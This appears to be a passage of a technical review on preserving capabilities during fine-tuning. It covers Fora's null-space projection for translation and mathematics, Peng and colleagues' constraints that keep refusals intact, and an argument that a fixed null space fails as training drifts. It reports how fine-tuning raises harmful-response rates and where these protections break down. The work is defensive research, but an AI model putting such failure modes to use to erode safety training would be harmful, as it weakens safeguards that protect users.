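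Fine-tuning on one task usually damaged dissimilar tasks, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important components. In a further experiment, the researchers intervened on the updates by freezing the shared components during training. Performance on the other task improved in all nine cases, by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers did not compare this with freezing an equal number of other components, so some of the benefit may come from training fewer weights.

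### Protecting the directions that a capability uses

If an update damages a capability through the input directions that the capability uses, keeping the update out of those directions should prevent the damage. Zhou and Xie (2026) tested this prediction in *Fora*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to translate between English and Chinese, then fine-tuned it on COGS, a test of converting sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning.

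For each linear layer, they collected the inputs it received on translation prompts and found the 16 directions with the most energy, the columns of a matrix Q. They then wrote the update as

ΔW = P_U·M·(I − QQᵀ)

Whatever value training gives M, the component of an input along the 16 directions does not affect the update's output. P_U prevents the update from changing the layer's output along the 100 main output directions of the original weights. The complete Fora method adds a small second term that can rescale the weaker components of the original weights. For comparison, the researchers replaced Q with the 100 main input directions of the weights themselves.

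| Training on COGS | COGS accuracy | Translation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.35 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 4.74 |
| Weights' main input directions protected | 98.9% | 4.86 |
| Translation's input directions protected | 98.6% | 4.39 |
| Complete Fora method | 98.7% | 4.39 |

Protecting translation's directions avoided about 90% of the rise in perplexity and barely reduced performance on the new task. Protecting the weights' main directions did not help, even though it blocked six times as many directions. The figures are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, but Fora had lower perplexity than either alternative in every run.

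The approach also worked with the tasks in reverse order. A model trained on school mathematics scored 49.7% in mathematics before learning to translate. That score fell to 47.4% with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 48.8% with Fora, which learned translation slightly less well.

These results support the idea that whether an update is harmful depends on the inputs as well as the weights. They don't establish that the protected directions are specific to translation or mathematics. In the mathematics experiment, protecting 4 directions worked about as well as protecting 64, and the few strongest directions may be common to almost all text, as the average activation would be. Protecting translation with directions taken from mathematics would test this, as would protecting random directions. Zhou and Xie plan to test random directions but have not reported the results. All their experiments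 use one 1.7-billion-parameter model.

### Limits of a fixed null space

Fora blocks only the strongest input directions. Peng and colleagues' method for preserving refusals goes further by confining the updates of certain MLP matrices to directions that harmful prompts hardly use. It also penalises changes in internal features linked to refusal. On Llama 2 7B, averaged over three tasks, 52% of responses were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and 11% with both constraints. Task accuracy was 85% in both cases. Peng and colleagues found that each constraint helped alone and that the combination worked best on all four models they tested.

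Their published algorithm projects the gradient before each step. This keeps plain gradient descent within the null space, but Adam then rescales the projected gradient, which could move the step partly out of it. Fora projects the finished update instead, so the constraint holds whatever the optimiser does to M.

The choice of inputs is a more fundamental limit. Projecting an update onto a null space computed from one set of harmful prompts may not preserve the model's response to a request that activates other directions. Zhou and Xie used 500 to 1,000 inputs to find the directions to protect, and have not tested how the result depends on the number or subject of those inputs.

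Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a null space fixed at the start also fails because training moves the model. Even if the first gradient avoids the few directions in parameter space along which a small step most damages safe behaviour, the gradient can turn towards them as the weights move.

Fine-tuning can damage safety even if the first gradient step does not affect it. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. Safety depends only on b, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab. The first gradient step changes only a. Once a is positive, increasing b also lowers the loss, so after a short training time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. If the damage is proportional to b², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for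 early training, under assumptions about the curvature of the loss.

Their theorem covers training without a projection. In the example, a projection that holds b at zero stops the drift completely. The projection fails only if the sensitive direction changes. Suppose safety depends on b + a² instead. At the start, b is still the only sensitive direction, but a becomes sensitive as it grows. The damage is then proportional to a⁴, even with b held at zero.

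It is still unclear whether this happens quickly enough in real models to defeat a projection, and the paper's main experiments do not train with one. In full fine-tuning, the overlap between the final update and the directions that were sensitive at the start separated most of the datasets that made models harmful from the harmless ones, so those directions must have remained at least partly relevant. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly separate them.

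The argument also does not apply if every layer's null space is exact, because Lanzillotta and Hofmann's result implies that the outputs on the reference prompts then cannot change.

With Peng and colleagues' method, the harmfulness score rose from 35 to 68 as the learning rate increased to 0.0001. This is consistent with the null space losing protection as training moves the model. However, their null space is only approximate, so larger training steps would also do more damage even if its directions never rotated. Comparing a fixed projection with one recomputed during training would distinguish the two explanations.
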